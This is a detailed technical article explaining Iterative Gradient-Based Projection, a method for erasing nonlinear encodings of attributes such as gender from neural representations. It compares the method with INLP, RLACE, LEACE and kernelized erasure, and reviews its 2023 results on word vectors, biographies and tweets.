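# Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP): erasing nonlinear encodings of protected attributes

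## What it means to erase an attribute, and how linear methods do it

Iterative Gradient-Based Projection (IGBP) removes an attribute, such as gender or race, from the vectors of numbers that a neural network uses to represent words, texts or images. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov proposed it in *Shielded Representations* (2023) because the usual methods removed only linear traces of an attribute, which a weighted sum of the numbers can detect. Neural networks also encode attributes nonlinearly, in combinations of the numbers that no weighted sum can detect. IGBP trains a small neural classifier to predict the attribute, moves every vector to a point where that classifier is undecided, and repeats. It removes more of the nonlinear information than linear methods do, but later tests, including those in *MANCE* (2026), still recover part of it.

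IGBP is a method for concept erasure, which removes a chosen attribute, called the protected attribute, from a network's representations (the vectors that encode its inputs). Afterwards, nobody should be able to predict the attribute from the representations, but the other information should remain. IGBP generalises one of the linear methods, and its central step is easier to follow once you know how those methods work.

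### A biography classifier that should not use gender

Suppose a recruiter wants software that infers a person's occupation from an online biography. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) built such classifiers from 397,340 English biographies covering 28 occupations. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in their test data. A classifier based on which words appeared in each biography recognised 71% of the male surgeons but only 54.5% of the female ones, so women made up 11.6% of the surgeons it correctly identified. Relying on this classifier would therefore worsen the existing gender imbalance among the surgeons the recruiter finds.

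Deleting first names and words such as "she" and "his" does not remove all the information about gender from a text. After De-Arteaga and colleagues deleted them, new classifiers still predicted the subject's gender with 65.5% to 68.2% accuracy on a sample with equal numbers of men and women in each occupation, where guessing gives 50%. Words like "husband" and "mother" carried some of the signal, but so many words correlate with gender that deleting them all would not be feasible.

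In a neural classifier, one can also intervene on the representation. A language model such as BERT first turns the biography into a representation, here a vector of 768 numbers, and a simple final layer predicts the occupation from that vector. To test whether the vector encodes gender, one trains a probe, a separate classifier that predicts the attribute from the representation. Leakage is the accuracy of a new probe trained after erasure. The probe must be new because an eraser built around an old probe may make that probe fail while leaving information that other probes can still use.

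Leakage is hard to interpret without the majority baseline, the accuracy of always guessing the more common class. Among the surgeons above, a probe that always answers "man" is right 85.4% of the time without using the vector. In a balanced sample, the same accuracy would mean that erasure had largely failed. Setting every vector to zero would trivially reach the baseline, so experimenters also measure accuracy on a control task, here naming the occupation, to see how much other information survived.

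An alternative to editing a language model's output is to retrain the model to leave gender out. Retraining is expensive, however, and Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, add that users often have no access to the model's internal parameters. Retraining may also fail to remove the attribute. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, cite earlier experiments in which two of them trained networks against an adversary that tried to extract demographic attributes. Even when the attribute seemed hidden, a different classifier of the same architecture could often still extract it.

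Sometimes a recipient gets only the vectors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a hospital that shares representations of chest X-rays, instead of the images, so that others can detect collapsed lungs. Those vectors may also reveal which patients have a chest tube, a sign of past invasive treatment. The hospital can fit an eraser once on its own labelled data and apply it to every vector before release, without changing the model that produced the vectors.

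### What counts as erased

One kind of probe may be unable to recover an attribute from a representation while another can, so a definition of successful erasure has to specify which probes it covers. *Null It Out* defines success by accuracy. A set of vectors guards an attribute against a family of classifiers if no classifier in the family predicts the attribute more accurately than the majority baseline.

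*LEACE* (Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues, 2023) instead uses loss, the penalty that a probe minimises during training. A linear predictor gives a representation x the score θᵀx + b, which is the sum of x's entries weighted by θ, plus a constant b. A representation has linear guardedness if no such predictor achieves a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any loss that is convex in the prediction. A loss is convex if the penalty for the average of two predictions is never higher than the average of their penalties. The logistic loss, a common choice for training classifiers, is convex. Accuracy does not correspond to any convex loss, because an error counts the same whether the score falls just short of the threshold or far from it.

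Nonlinear guardedness requires that no predictor, linear or nonlinear, does better than a constant guess. Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti (2026), in *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure*, formulate the goal as statistical independence. The men's and women's vectors must then follow the same distribution, not just have the same mean.

### INLP, RLACE and LEACE

Iterative Nullspace Projection (INLP), the method of *Null It Out*, begins by training a linear classifier with weights θ to predict the attribute. It then removes from every vector the component that lies along θ:

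x ← x − (θᵀx / θᵀθ) θ

Afterwards θᵀx is zero for every biography, so all the vectors lie in the classifier's null space, the set of points it scores zero, and its weights no longer help predict gender. Other directions may still predict gender, so INLP trains a new classifier on the projected vectors, projects again, and repeats until no linear classifier beats the baseline. The result is a single matrix, the product of all the projections.

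For a binary attribute, each round removes one dimension. Ravfogel and colleagues used 300 classifiers on BERT's 768-dimensional representations of biographies, then froze the network and retrained only the final occupation layer on what remained. They also noticed that an attribute hidden across a whole dataset can still be predictable within one group, such as nurses. In their fairness experiments, they therefore trained each round's gender classifier on the biographies of one randomly chosen occupation.

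INLP may need so many rounds because the direction that best predicts an attribute is not necessarily the one whose removal best hides it. For example, let x₁ = a + u and x₂ = u, where a is the protected attribute, coded +1 or −1, and u is unrelated information worth keeping, with mean zero and large variance. The weights θ = (1, −1) recover the attribute exactly, because x₁ − x₂ = a. Projecting out that direction turns both numbers into u + a/2, which still contains the attribute. A second round removes the direction (1, 1), which sets both numbers to zero and destroys u as well.

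Ravfogel, Twiton and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Adversarial Concept Erasure*, took this as their starting point. Their method, RLACE, chooses the projection by its effect on the best possible linear opponent. The formulation is a minimax game:

min over θ, max over P, of Σₙ ℓ(zₙ, θᵀPxₙ)

Here zₙ is the attribute of the n-th example, ℓ is the loss, and P is an orthogonal projection that removes exactly k dimensions. The linear adversary chooses θ to minimise the loss, while the eraser chooses P to maximise it. The user fixes k in advance, ideally at the smallest value that still maximises the loss. In the two-number example, k = 1 is enough, and RLACE would remove the direction (1, 0), leaving (0, u).

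P is difficult to optimise directly because the average of two projections is usually not a projection. RLACE therefore enlarges the set of projections to include all such averages, which gives a convex set called the Fantope. It then alternates between a gradient step on θ that lowers the loss and a gradient step on P that raises it, moving P back into the Fantope each time. For linear regression the game has an exact solution, and Ravfogel and colleagues show that removing one direction is enough, the one given by the covariance between the representation and the attribute. INLP's first regression direction generally differs from this one, so INLP may remove more dimensions than necessary.

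For a binary attribute, that covariance points along the difference between the two class means. In *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush*, Haghighatkhah, Fokkens and colleagues (2022) tested removing only this direction. They found that a single projection gave linear protection comparable to INLP's many rounds and disturbed the rest of the space less. Belrose and colleagues then proved that, in general, a representation linearly guards an attribute if and only if every class has the same mean vector, or equivalently if every coordinate has zero covariance with the attribute.

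If the class means coincide, no linear predictor can beat the best constant guess under a convex loss. By Jensen's inequality, the average loss within a class is at least the loss at that class's average score, which for a linear predictor is its score at the class mean. When the means coincide, this score is the same for every class, so guessing it for every input does at least as well as the predictor. The converse follows from the logistic loss. At the best constant guess, its gradient with respect to the weights is proportional to the difference between the class means, so if the means differ, a small change in the weights lowers the loss.

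Many maps make class means equal. LEACE (LEAst-squares Concept Erasure) is the affine one, a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, that moves the vectors by the smallest mean squared distance. For a binary attribute, with μ the overall mean, Σ the covariance matrix (assumed invertible) and δ the difference between the class means, it reduces to

r(x) = x − δ · [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ)] / [δᵀΣ⁻¹δ]

Every vector moves parallel to δ, by an amount that depends on how strongly it indicates the attribute after accounting for correlations among the coordinates. In the two-number example, LEACE subtracts a from x₁ and returns (u, u), keeping both copies of u. For attributes with several values, the formula is r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ). The matrix W rescales the data to equal variance in all directions, P projects onto the directions that covary with the attribute, and W⁺ undoes the rescaling.

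LEACE has no training loop and can remove far fewer dimensions than INLP. When Belrose and colleagues used both methods to erase 18 part-of-speech tags from BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions, while INLP removed 360 over 20 rounds without fully erasing the tags.

The guarantee has limits even against linear probes because, as He and colleagues note, the class means are exactly equal only in the data used to fit the eraser. In new data they will differ somewhat. The guarantee also doesn't extend to every model built on the erased vectors. *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications* (2022) proves that a two-class classifier trained on guarded vectors leaks little about a binary attribute through its predictions. With more classes, as in an occupation classifier with 28, the usual softmax output adds a nonlinearity, and the predicted labels can then reveal the attribute.

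### Eight points that linear erasure leaves unchanged

Equal means are a weak requirement, as eight points in a plane are enough to show.

| Class | Points | x₁ + x₂ | x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | (2, 1), (1, 2) | 3 | 2 |
| positive | (−2, −1), (−1, −2) | −3 | 2 |
| negative | (2, −1), (−1, 2) | 1 | −2 |
| negative | (−2, 1), (1, −2) | −1 | −2 |

Both classes have their mean at (0, 0), so δ is zero and LEACE leaves every point where it is. INLP with logistic regression also removes nothing, because the best weights are θ = 0, which gives no direction to project out. For RLACE, all directions are equally good. Yet the sign of x₁x₂ gives the class without error, and a small neural network could easily learn that rule.

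A linear classifier can also beat the majority baseline of 50% on these points. Predicting "positive" whenever x₁ + x₂ exceeds 2 is right for all four negative points and two of the four positive ones, an accuracy of 75%, and no straight line does better. This does not contradict the theorem, which concerns convex losses. Used as a score, x₁ + x₂ − 2 has an average logistic loss of 1.42, compared with 0.69 for a constant guess of even odds. The loss is higher because the two misclassified positive points get a score of −5, and logistic loss penalizes such confident errors heavily, while accuracy counts all errors equally. These eight points are thus linearly guarded by the definition in *LEACE* but not by the one in *Null It Out*, and leakage measured as accuracy can exceed the baseline even when LEACE has worked exactly as proved.

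The classes here differ in the shape of their distributions, so Saillenfest and Lemberger try to match the whole distributions, which is a much stronger condition than matching the means.

### Kernelized concept erasure

Linear methods can handle nonlinear information if they are applied to nonlinear features of the data. *Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) uses kernels for this. A kernel is a function that gives the inner product of two vectors in a larger feature space without computing the features. For two-number vectors, the kernel (xᵀy + 1)² corresponds to six features: x₁², x₂², √2·x₁x₂, √2·x₁, √2·x₂ and 1. Among the eight points, only the product feature has a different mean in the two classes. In this space, a linear probe separates the classes perfectly, and a linear eraser removes that one feature.

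KCE applies the RLACE game to kernel features. Solving the game directly is too slow beyond a few hundred examples, so KCE uses the Nyström method to approximate the kernel with 1,024 features. Users need vectors in the original space, so KCE also trains a second network to produce vectors there whose kernel features match the erased ones as closely as possible. The match may be imperfect because some combinations of erased features don't correspond to any original vector. For example, if the features include x₁, x₂ and their product, no point in the plane has x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1 and a product of zero.

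Akbari and colleagues point out that even a perfect match in the feature space would protect only against adversaries that are linear in that space. In the six-feature example, the eraser deletes the product but leaves √2·x₁ and √2·x₂, so a probe can recover the class by multiplying them. Full independence would follow only if the kernel happened to give the data a roughly Gaussian distribution.

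Ravfogel and colleagues hoped to find one kernel whose feature space held all the gender information in a set of word vectors. They tried several kernels, including polynomial, Gaussian, Laplace and sigmoid, as well as mixtures. Most gave reasonable protection against a probe with the same kernel and settings. The protection did not carry over even to a polynomial kernel with different settings, which amounts to a different set of features. A neural network with one hidden layer recovered gender whichever kernel they had used for erasure. Belrose and colleagues later conjectured that guarding against every nonlinear adversary without badly damaging the representation is intractable, unless one knows in detail how the data arose. Iskander and colleagues took a more practical approach, replacing the fixed kernel with a neural network newly trained in each round to find whatever nonlinear trace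 remains.

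## How IGBP moves a representation to the decision boundary

A linear probe's weights give a single direction, which INLP deletes from every vector. The neural probe in IGBP has no single direction to delete, because its output, the logit f(x), may rise with x₁ in one part of the space and fall with x₁ in another. The logit is positive when the probe predicts one class, negative when it predicts the other, and zero on the decision boundary. IGBP moves each vector x along the gradient ∇f(x), the direction in which the logit rises fastest at x, far enough to reach the boundary.

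### From cross-entropy to the projective loss

The probe converts the logit into a probability for the positive class, p = 1/(1 + e^(−f(x))). Let p_t be the probability it gives to the class a vector really belongs to. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss, −log p_t, so an obvious way to hide the attribute is to move each vector in the direction that increases this loss. Iskander and colleagues show why this works badly. For a vector of the positive class, the gradient of the loss is

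∇L = −(1 − p_t) ∇f(x)

and for the negative class the sign is plus. The factor 1 − p_t is smallest for the vectors that reveal the attribute most clearly. A positive vector with a logit of 5 has p_t = 0.993, which makes the factor 0.007. At a logit of 0.5 the factor is 0.378. If the probe's gradient is equally steep at both vectors, the first one has ten times as far to go and moves about 56 times less. Misclassified vectors even move the wrong way, since increasing their loss pushes them further from the boundary.

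Iskander and colleagues replace cross-entropy with what they call the projective loss:

L_P = ½ (log p_t − log(1 − p_t))²

The expression in brackets is the log-odds of the true class, which equals f(x) for a positive vector and −f(x) for a negative one. Squaring removes the sign, so L_P = ½ f(x)², and its gradient is f(x)∇f(x). The loss is lowest at p_t = 0.5, where the probe is undecided, and grows with the probe's confidence whether or not the probe is right. IGBP takes one step down this gradient, with a step size of 1/‖∇f(x)‖²:

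x′ = x − f(x) ∇f(x) / ‖∇f(x)‖²

The step size comes from the linear approximation f(x + r) ≈ f(x) + ∇f(x)ᵀr, which holds for a small displacement r. The formula gives the shortest r that makes the right-hand side zero, and its length is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. Cross-entropy would move vectors along the same line, because any loss that depends on x only through f(x) has a gradient parallel to ∇f(x). The new loss and step size only determine how far each vector moves along that line and make it move towards the boundary.

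### The step inside a linear region

For a linear probe f(x) = θᵀx, the gradient is θ everywhere, and the update becomes x − (θᵀx / θᵀθ) θ. This is INLP's projection, so INLP is a special case of IGBP. If the probe also has a constant b, the update moves the vectors onto the plane θᵀx + b = 0. Compared with INLP, this shifts every vector by the same amount, which makes no difference to a later probe that has its own constant.

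IGBP's usual probe has one hidden layer of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of the vector's entries and outputs the sum if it is positive, or zero otherwise. In matrix form, f(x) = θᵀ ReLU(Wx). For a given x, let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for every unit whose sum is positive and a 0 for every other unit. Then f(x) = θᵀDWx, a linear function of x with weights θ_r = WᵀDθ. These weights stay the same until x crosses a point where some unit switches on or off. The part of the space within which they stay the same is called a linear region. Inside it the gradient is θ_r, and the step is

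x′ = x − (θ_rᵀx / θ_rᵀθ_r) θ_r

This is again INLP's projection, but with weights that hold only in that region. Iskander and colleagues omit constants from this derivation. Including them makes the numerator θ_rᵀx + b_r, where b_r also varies by region.

On the eight points that linear erasers left in place, the probe f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| − |x₁ − x₂| is 2 at every positive point and −2 at every negative one. It is a ReLU network with four hidden units, since |u| = ReLU(u) + ReLU(−u). The diagonals x₁ = x₂ and x₁ = −x₂ divide the plane into four regions, and f is linear in each.

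| Region | f in that region | Positive point | Negative point | Both move to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | 2x₂ | (2, 1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
| top | 2x₁ | (1, 2) | (−1, 2) | (0, 2) |
| left | −2x₂ | (−2, −1) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| bottom | −2x₁ | (−1, −2) | (1, −2) | (0, −2) |

At (2, 1) the logit is 2 and the gradient is (0, 2), so the point moves to (2, 1) − 2·(0, 2)/4 = (2, 0). The negative point (2, −1) has the same gradient and the opposite logit, so it also moves to (2, 0). Each of the four final locations holds one point of each class, so no predictor can exceed 50% accuracy. No other information is lost, because the location still shows which of the four pairs a point came from.

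### When a step misses the boundary

The step is exact in this example because every point stays in the region it started from. The step can miss the boundary when f(x) = |x₁| + |x₂| − 1, whose boundary is a diamond around the origin. At (2, 0.5) the logit is 1.5 and the gradient is (1, 1), so the step leads to (1.25, −0.25). This step crosses the x₁-axis, below which the gradient is (1, −1), so the logit there is 0.5 instead of zero. The probe still classifies the point as positive, but less confidently.

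Iskander and colleagues describe the update as a single-step projection that leaves the probe unable to predict the attribute. For a ReLU probe, this is guaranteed only if the vector stays in the same linear region of the probe. Vectors with a small gradient are more likely to leave their region, because the step length is |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖. The formula is undefined where the gradient is zero, and the published algorithm has no rule for that case.

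A second step with the same probe would correct the miss, taking the point from (1.25, −0.25) to (1, 0), which is on the boundary. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015) had already repeated the step like this in *DeepFool*, to look for the smallest change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. For a two-class classifier, they approximate f linearly at the current image, move to the zero of the approximation, and repeat until the sign of f flips. They enlarge the total change by 2% to get across the boundary. Their formula for each step is the same as IGBP's, and they identify it as Newton's method for solving f(x) = 0 when there are more unknowns than equations.

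Iskander and colleagues call their loss novel and do not cite *DeepFool*. *MANCE* later described IGBP's update as a Newton step, so the step itself was not new in 2023. IGBP's contribution was to use the step for erasure, applying it once per probe before training the next probe.

*DeepFool* also shows why one probe is not enough. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues changed the labels that GoogLeNet, an image classifier, gave to images by altering each image by an average of 0.19% of its norm (its length as a vector). This left nearly all of the image intact.

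### Training, stopping and new vectors

IGBP therefore alternates between training and moving:

1. Train a new probe on the current vectors and their attribute labels.
2. Add the probe to a saved list.
3. Move every vector by one step.
4. Return to the start unless the stopping rule applies.

By default, the hidden layer is as wide as the input, so a probe for BERT's 768-number vectors has 768 hidden units. For the eight points, the default would be two hidden units. The probe above needs four, but two are enough for f(x) = |x₁ + x₂| − 2, which is 1 at every positive point and −1 at every negative one. One step moves (2, 1) to (1.5, 0.5) and (2, −1) to (2.5, −0.5). All eight points are now on this probe's decision boundary, but a new probe can still classify them perfectly, because |x₁ − x₂| is 1 for every positive point and 3 for every negative one. A second step, using |x₁ − x₂| − 2 as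 the probe, merges the points at the same four locations as before.

The run ends when a newly trained probe's accuracy comes within 2% of the majority baseline. It also ends if accuracy on the main task, such as naming the occupation, falls below 98% of its original value on the development data (78.4% if it started at 80%). This second condition can end the run while the attribute is still easy to predict. The first condition only tests probes of the kind that IGBP trains, so other kinds may still be able to predict the attribute.

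IGBP passes a vector from outside the training data through the saved probes in their original order. The order matters because the second probe learned its boundary from vectors that the first step had already moved. This requires no labels, because squaring the log-odds in the projective loss removes the class from the formula. The recruiter from the previous section could therefore erase gender from a new biography without knowing the person's gender.

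The saved list of probes takes memory to store and time to apply. INLP combines all its rounds into a single 768 × 768 matrix of about 590,000 numbers. IGBP stores about that many weights for each round, or roughly 30 million for 50 rounds, compared with 110 million in BERT itself. Each vector also needs a forward and a backward pass through every probe. Iskander and colleagues list slower inference as a limitation and hope to find a single probe to replace the sequence. Fitting can be quick, however. *MANCE* reports that, for a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, IGBP took 20 to 24 seconds and INLP took 287, mostly because INLP's classifiers ran on the CPU.

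For a continuous attribute such as age, the probe predicts a number, and the same step moves each vector to a point where the prediction is zero. Subtracting the mean age first would make sense, so that zero stands for the average age. Iskander and colleagues describe the continuous variant in an appendix but report no experiments with it.

Training requires attribute labels, usually many of them. Iskander, Radinsky and Belinkov (2024) avoided the need for labels in *Leveraging Prototypical Representations for Mitigating Social Bias without Demographic Information* by fine-tuning the language model so that each biography is equally similar to prototype sentences about a man and about a woman.

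### Does IGBP preserve rank?

INLP lowers the rank of the representations (the number of independent dimensions the vectors span). Iskander and colleagues write that IGBP does not lower it, which they argue is another advantage of using a nonlinear probe.

Within a single linear region, IGBP loses a dimension just as INLP does, because its step flattens the region onto a plane by removing the component along θ_r. But θ_r differs between regions, so the flattened pieces lie at different angles and together can still span the whole space. After the step with the four-unit probe, the eight points lie on both axes and have rank 2, whereas INLP's projection would put them all on one line. The claim is right in this sense, but an unchanged rank does not mean that little information was lost. For example, every point on the segment from (2, 1) to (2, −1) moves to (2, 0), and the rank is still 2.

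Preserving rank can even hinder erasure. Suppose that the first round has put every vector on the x₁-axis, and that the sign of x₁ still gives the class. Since x₂ is now zero for every vector, the next probe's weight on x₂ has no effect on its training loss and may stay close to its random starting value. If the probe is f(x) = x₁ + 0.5x₂, the step sends (x₁, 0) to (0.2x₁, −0.4x₁). The probe's output is now zero for every vector, but the sign of either coordinate still gives the class. The step has moved some of the signal into x₂, which the first round had cleared, so a later round has to remove it again. This cannot happen in INLP because, as Ravfogel and colleagues prove, its successive classifiers are orthogonal. The second classifier would have no weight on x₂, and its projection would send every vector to the origin.

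*Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* (Kumar, Tan and Sharma, 2022) proved that INLP's projections keep shrinking the vectors' norms, which can reach zero after enough rounds. The claim about rank was a response to this result, but norm and rank are different quantities, and a nonlinear probe does not by itself prevent shrinking. In the derivation without constants, the plane for every region passes through the origin, and an orthogonal projection onto such a plane never lengthens a vector. With constants, a projection can lengthen a vector, as in the two-unit example, where the first probe contains the constant −2 and the first step increases the norm of (2, −1) from 2.24 to 2.55.

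### Probes that learn more than the attribute

Kumar and colleagues make a more basic objection about what a probe learns. They consider a case that should suit INLP well, in which some coordinates of the representation encode only the protected attribute, others encode only the task, and the attribute's coordinates are enough to predict it perfectly. They study a linear max-margin probe, which places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest training points. If the task coordinates also happen to separate those points by attribute, the probe gives the task coordinates some weight because this widens the margin.

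Erasure then alters information it should have kept. Let x₁ encode profession and x₂ encode gender. A fair classifier that predicts profession from the sign of x₁ alone gives the same prediction for a man at (0.3, 1) and a woman at (0.3, −1). Suppose the gender probe has weights (1, 2) when it should have (0, 1). INLP's projection then moves the man to (−0.16, 0.08) and the woman to (0.64, −0.32), so the classifier assigns them different professions. Kumar and colleagues prove that later projections cannot undo this mixing of profession and gender.

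They also tested INLP on classifiers they had trained not to use the protected attribute, so removing it should have had no effect. In one test, the task was to detect number words in a sentence, and the attribute was sentence length. After enough projections, task accuracy fell to 50%, the same as guessing. It fell faster when sentence length and number words were more strongly correlated.

Kumar and colleagues also prove that training a network against an adversarial probe can fail to remove the attribute, and they conjecture that other probe-based methods fail similarly. They did not study IGBP, which came later, but it could fail in the same way as INLP because it moves vectors along the probe's whole gradient, including any part that comes from task information. Its published algorithm trains each probe on all occupations together, so a probe may learn to treat signs of nursing as evidence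 that the subject is a woman. INLP's fairness experiments prevented this by training each classifier on examples from a single occupation. Iskander and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on the quality of the probe, but they respond only to the point about shrinking.

Stopping early may not avoid the problem either. In the number-word test, where the two labels agreed in 80% of the sentences, task accuracy began to drop after about seven projections. By then, changing a sentence's length changed the classifier's predicted probability by about 25%, more than before INLP began. A rule like IGBP's, which ends the projections once task accuracy falls, could stop at such a point. However, Kumar and colleagues kept the task classifier fixed in this test, and retraining it on the erased vectors might give a different result.

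## What the 2023 experiments found

Iskander and colleagues compared IGBP with INLP, RLACE and KCE on word vectors, biographies and tweets. Nonlinear probes recovered far less of the attribute after IGBP than after most of the other methods, but in all but one test the probes still exceeded the majority baseline by more than ten points. IGBP lowered accuracy on the main task by 1.0 to 1.6 points. The results are averages over five runs on models that are small by today's standards, such as RoBERTa, which has 123 million parameters.

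### Gender in word vectors

GloVe gives each word the same vector of 300 numbers in every sentence. Researchers who first tried to remove gender from these vectors considered a word unbiased if its vector had no component along one direction, the difference between the vectors for "he" and "she". *Lipstick on a Pig* (Gonen and Goldberg, 2019) showed that debiasing by this standard mostly hid the bias. After debiasing, "nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but it is still close to "receptionist" and "caregiver".

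The main test used the 5,000 words with the strongest original bias. A classifier was trained on 1,000 of them to predict which gender each word had leaned towards, then tested on the other 4,000. The classifier was a support vector machine (SVM) with an RBF kernel, which compares each word with the training words and can learn curved boundaries. It was right for 88.9% of the test words after one debiasing method and 96.5% after another.

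Iskander and colleagues ran a larger version of this test. From the 150,000 most common words, they took the 7,500 that leaned most towards "he" and the 7,500 that leaned most towards "she". They erased gender with each method, then trained new SVMs, one linear and one with an RBF kernel. Ravfogel and colleagues report a majority baseline of 50.6% for the same data.

| Method | Linear leakage (%) | RBF leakage (%) | WEAT d, maths | WEAT d, science | WEAT d, career | SimLex |
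|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 1.57 | 1.63 | 1.69 | 0.400 |
| INLP | 55.0 | 94.4 | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.15 | 0.389 |
| RLACE | 53.8 | 92.5 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.389 |
| KCE | 60.0 | 96.2 | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.73 | 0.393 |
| IGBP | 56.6 | 69.9 | 0.73 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.387 |

All four methods removed most of the linear signal, with RLACE and INLP removing slightly more than IGBP. Only IGBP substantially reduced the RBF classifier's performance. IGBP's probes are ReLU networks, so some of the protection carried over to a different kind of classifier, but the RBF classifier still scored 69.9%, 19 points above the baseline.

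The Word Embedding Association Test (WEAT) measures stereotypes more directly. It tests, for example, whether science words are closer to men's names and art words closer to women's. An effect size (d) of zero means no association. IGBP has the lowest score in all three tests, but the comparison with INLP is doubtful. The INLP and RLACE scores are almost identical to those Ravfogel and colleagues published when they introduced RLACE, and the published scores came from removing a single direction. In *Null It Out*, none of the three associations remained statistically significant after 35 rounds of INLP. WEAT is also a poor test of nonlinear erasure, because linear and nonlinear kernels lowered the score equally in the KCE experiments.

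The 94.4% leakage figure for INLP is also puzzling, because in *Null It Out* an RBF classifier did no better than chance after 35 rounds, though a small neural network still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy. Iskander and colleagues do not say how many rounds of INLP they ran, and they did not try a neural probe on the word vectors.

The 2023 experiments also included Gonen and Goldberg's neighbour test. For each profession, the test measures what share of the 100 nearest words originally leaned towards a given gender. It then correlates these shares with the professions' own original biases. The correlation was 0.852 before erasure, 0.73 after INLP and 0.598 after IGBP, so much of the original clustering remained.

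IGBP did little damage to the word meanings captured by the vectors. The last column of the table shows how well the vectors match human similarity ratings for the word pairs in SimLex-999. IGBP lowered the correlation from 0.400 to 0.387, a slightly larger drop than the other methods caused.

### Biographies and tweets

The other experiments tested whether erasure makes a classifier fairer. De-Arteaga and colleagues built the Bias in Bios dataset by searching web pages for lines that begin with a name followed by "is a" and an occupation. The occupation is the label, the rest of the biography is the input, and the pronouns indicate the subject's gender. Iskander and colleagues used 255,000 biographies for training and 43,000 for testing. They took vectors from BERT and RoBERTa, both as released ("frozen") and after further training on the occupation task ("fine-tuned"). They then used logistic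 regression to predict the occupation from these vectors.

The tweets, known as DIAL, come from a corpus that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor built for *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media* (2016). The protected attribute is whether a tweet is in African American or Standard American English, as a proxy for the author's race. A model inferred this label from the author's location and the tweet's words. Elazar and Goldberg (2018), in *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data*, turned the corpus into a sentiment task by using emojis as labels for positive or negative mood and then deleting them. They warn that the corpus is an extreme case because the dialect labels depend so heavily on the language of the tweets. The vectors came from DeepMoji, a network trained to predict emojis.

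The measure of unfairness is the true-positive-rate gap. For each occupation y, it compares how often the classifier recognises women and men who really have that occupation:

gap(y) = P(predicts y | woman, occupation y) − P(predicts y | man, occupation y)

For the surgeons in the first section, the gap is 54.5 − 71 = −16.5 points. A root mean square combines the 28 gaps into one score. *What's in a Name?* (2019) used this instead of a plain average so that large gaps count more. Gaps of 0 and 20 points average 10 but have a root mean square of 14.1. For the tweets, the same calculation compares the two dialects within each sentiment class.

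Iskander and colleagues measured leakage by training a new ReLU network with two hidden layers of 512 units on the erased vectors. Each cell below gives task accuracy, gap and leakage, in percent or percentage points.

| Vectors | No erasure | INLP | RLACE | KCE | IGBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, frozen | 79.9 / 15.6 / 99.3 | 75.7 / 13.5 / 95.8 | 79.8 / 13.5 / 98.6 | 78.2 / 13.7 / 97.4 | 78.8 / 9.9 / 69.7 |
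| RoBERTa, frozen | 79.1 / 19.3 / 97.3 | 76.8 / 10.7 / 81.3 | 78.6 / 11.8 / 90.9 | 78.5 / 13.9 / 96.6 | 77.5 / 9.5 / 65.7 |
| BERT, fine-tuned | 85.2 / 13.5 / 98.5 | 85.1 / 12.7 / 97.1 | 85.1 / 12.9 / 98.3 | 84.9 / 12.8 / 98.7 | 83.7 / 9.6 / 65.5 |
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 84.1 / 14.6 / 99.0 | 83.8 / 14.2 / 97.7 | 83.9 / 14.2 / 98.8 | 83.9 / 14.3 / 98.3 | 82.9 / 10.8 / 65.7 |
| DeepMoji (tweets) | 73.9 / 30.2 / 75.7 | 69.6 / 17.6 / 62.3 | 73.0 / 13.5 / 61.9 | 72.9 / 29.3 / 73.6 | 72.9 / 9.2 / 56.5 |

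IGBP has the smallest gap and the lowest leakage in every row. On frozen BERT, it cut the gap from 15.55 to 9.87 points and leakage from 99.3% to 69.7%, while accuracy fell from 79.9% to 78.8%. Ravfogel and colleagues give a majority baseline of 53.5% for gender in their version of this dataset, so the remaining leakage is about 16 points above what a classifier would get by always guessing the majority gender.

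RLACE kept more accuracy than IGBP in every row, although the difference on the tweets is only 0.1 points. On the fine-tuned models, all three other methods kept more accuracy than IGBP. A user who cares mainly about accuracy and will only use a linear classifier might reasonably prefer RLACE. On frozen RoBERTa, IGBP kept 98.0% of the original accuracy, the threshold at which its stopping rule ends a run to protect the main task, but leakage was still 65.7%.

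Leakage and the gap do not always fall together. On frozen RoBERTa, INLP brought the gap to 10.7 points, close to IGBP's 9.5, even though the probe could still identify gender 81.3% of the time. Ravfogel and colleagues had already concluded from their RLACE experiments that the connection between the two measures is not clear-cut.

### How easily a probe learns the attribute

Two probes may reach the same accuracy although one needs far more examples than the other. Iskander and colleagues therefore also report compression, a measure from Voita and Titov's *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020). In this measure, a sender has all the vectors and their gender labels, and must send the labels to a receiver who has only the vectors. Without using the vectors, this takes one bit per label. Alternatively, the two can train identical probes on the labels sent so far.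 The next label then takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave that label. If p is 0.5, the label still takes one bit, but if p is 0.9, it takes only 0.15. Compression is the total number of bits needed without the vectors divided by the total needed with the probes. It is high when the probe can predict most labels after seeing only a few.

On frozen BERT, compression was 30.8 before erasure, 13.3 after RLACE, 11.7 after KCE, 7.8 after INLP and 1.66 after IGBP. The ranking is clear, but the absolute values look too high. On the tweets, IGBP's compression of 1.43 would mean about 0.70 bits per label, but a probe with 56.5% accuracy should need at least 0.87 bits if its probabilities are well calibrated. The calculation may have used base-2 logarithms for one message and natural logarithms for the other, which would inflate every value by a factor of 1.44 without changing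 the ranking.

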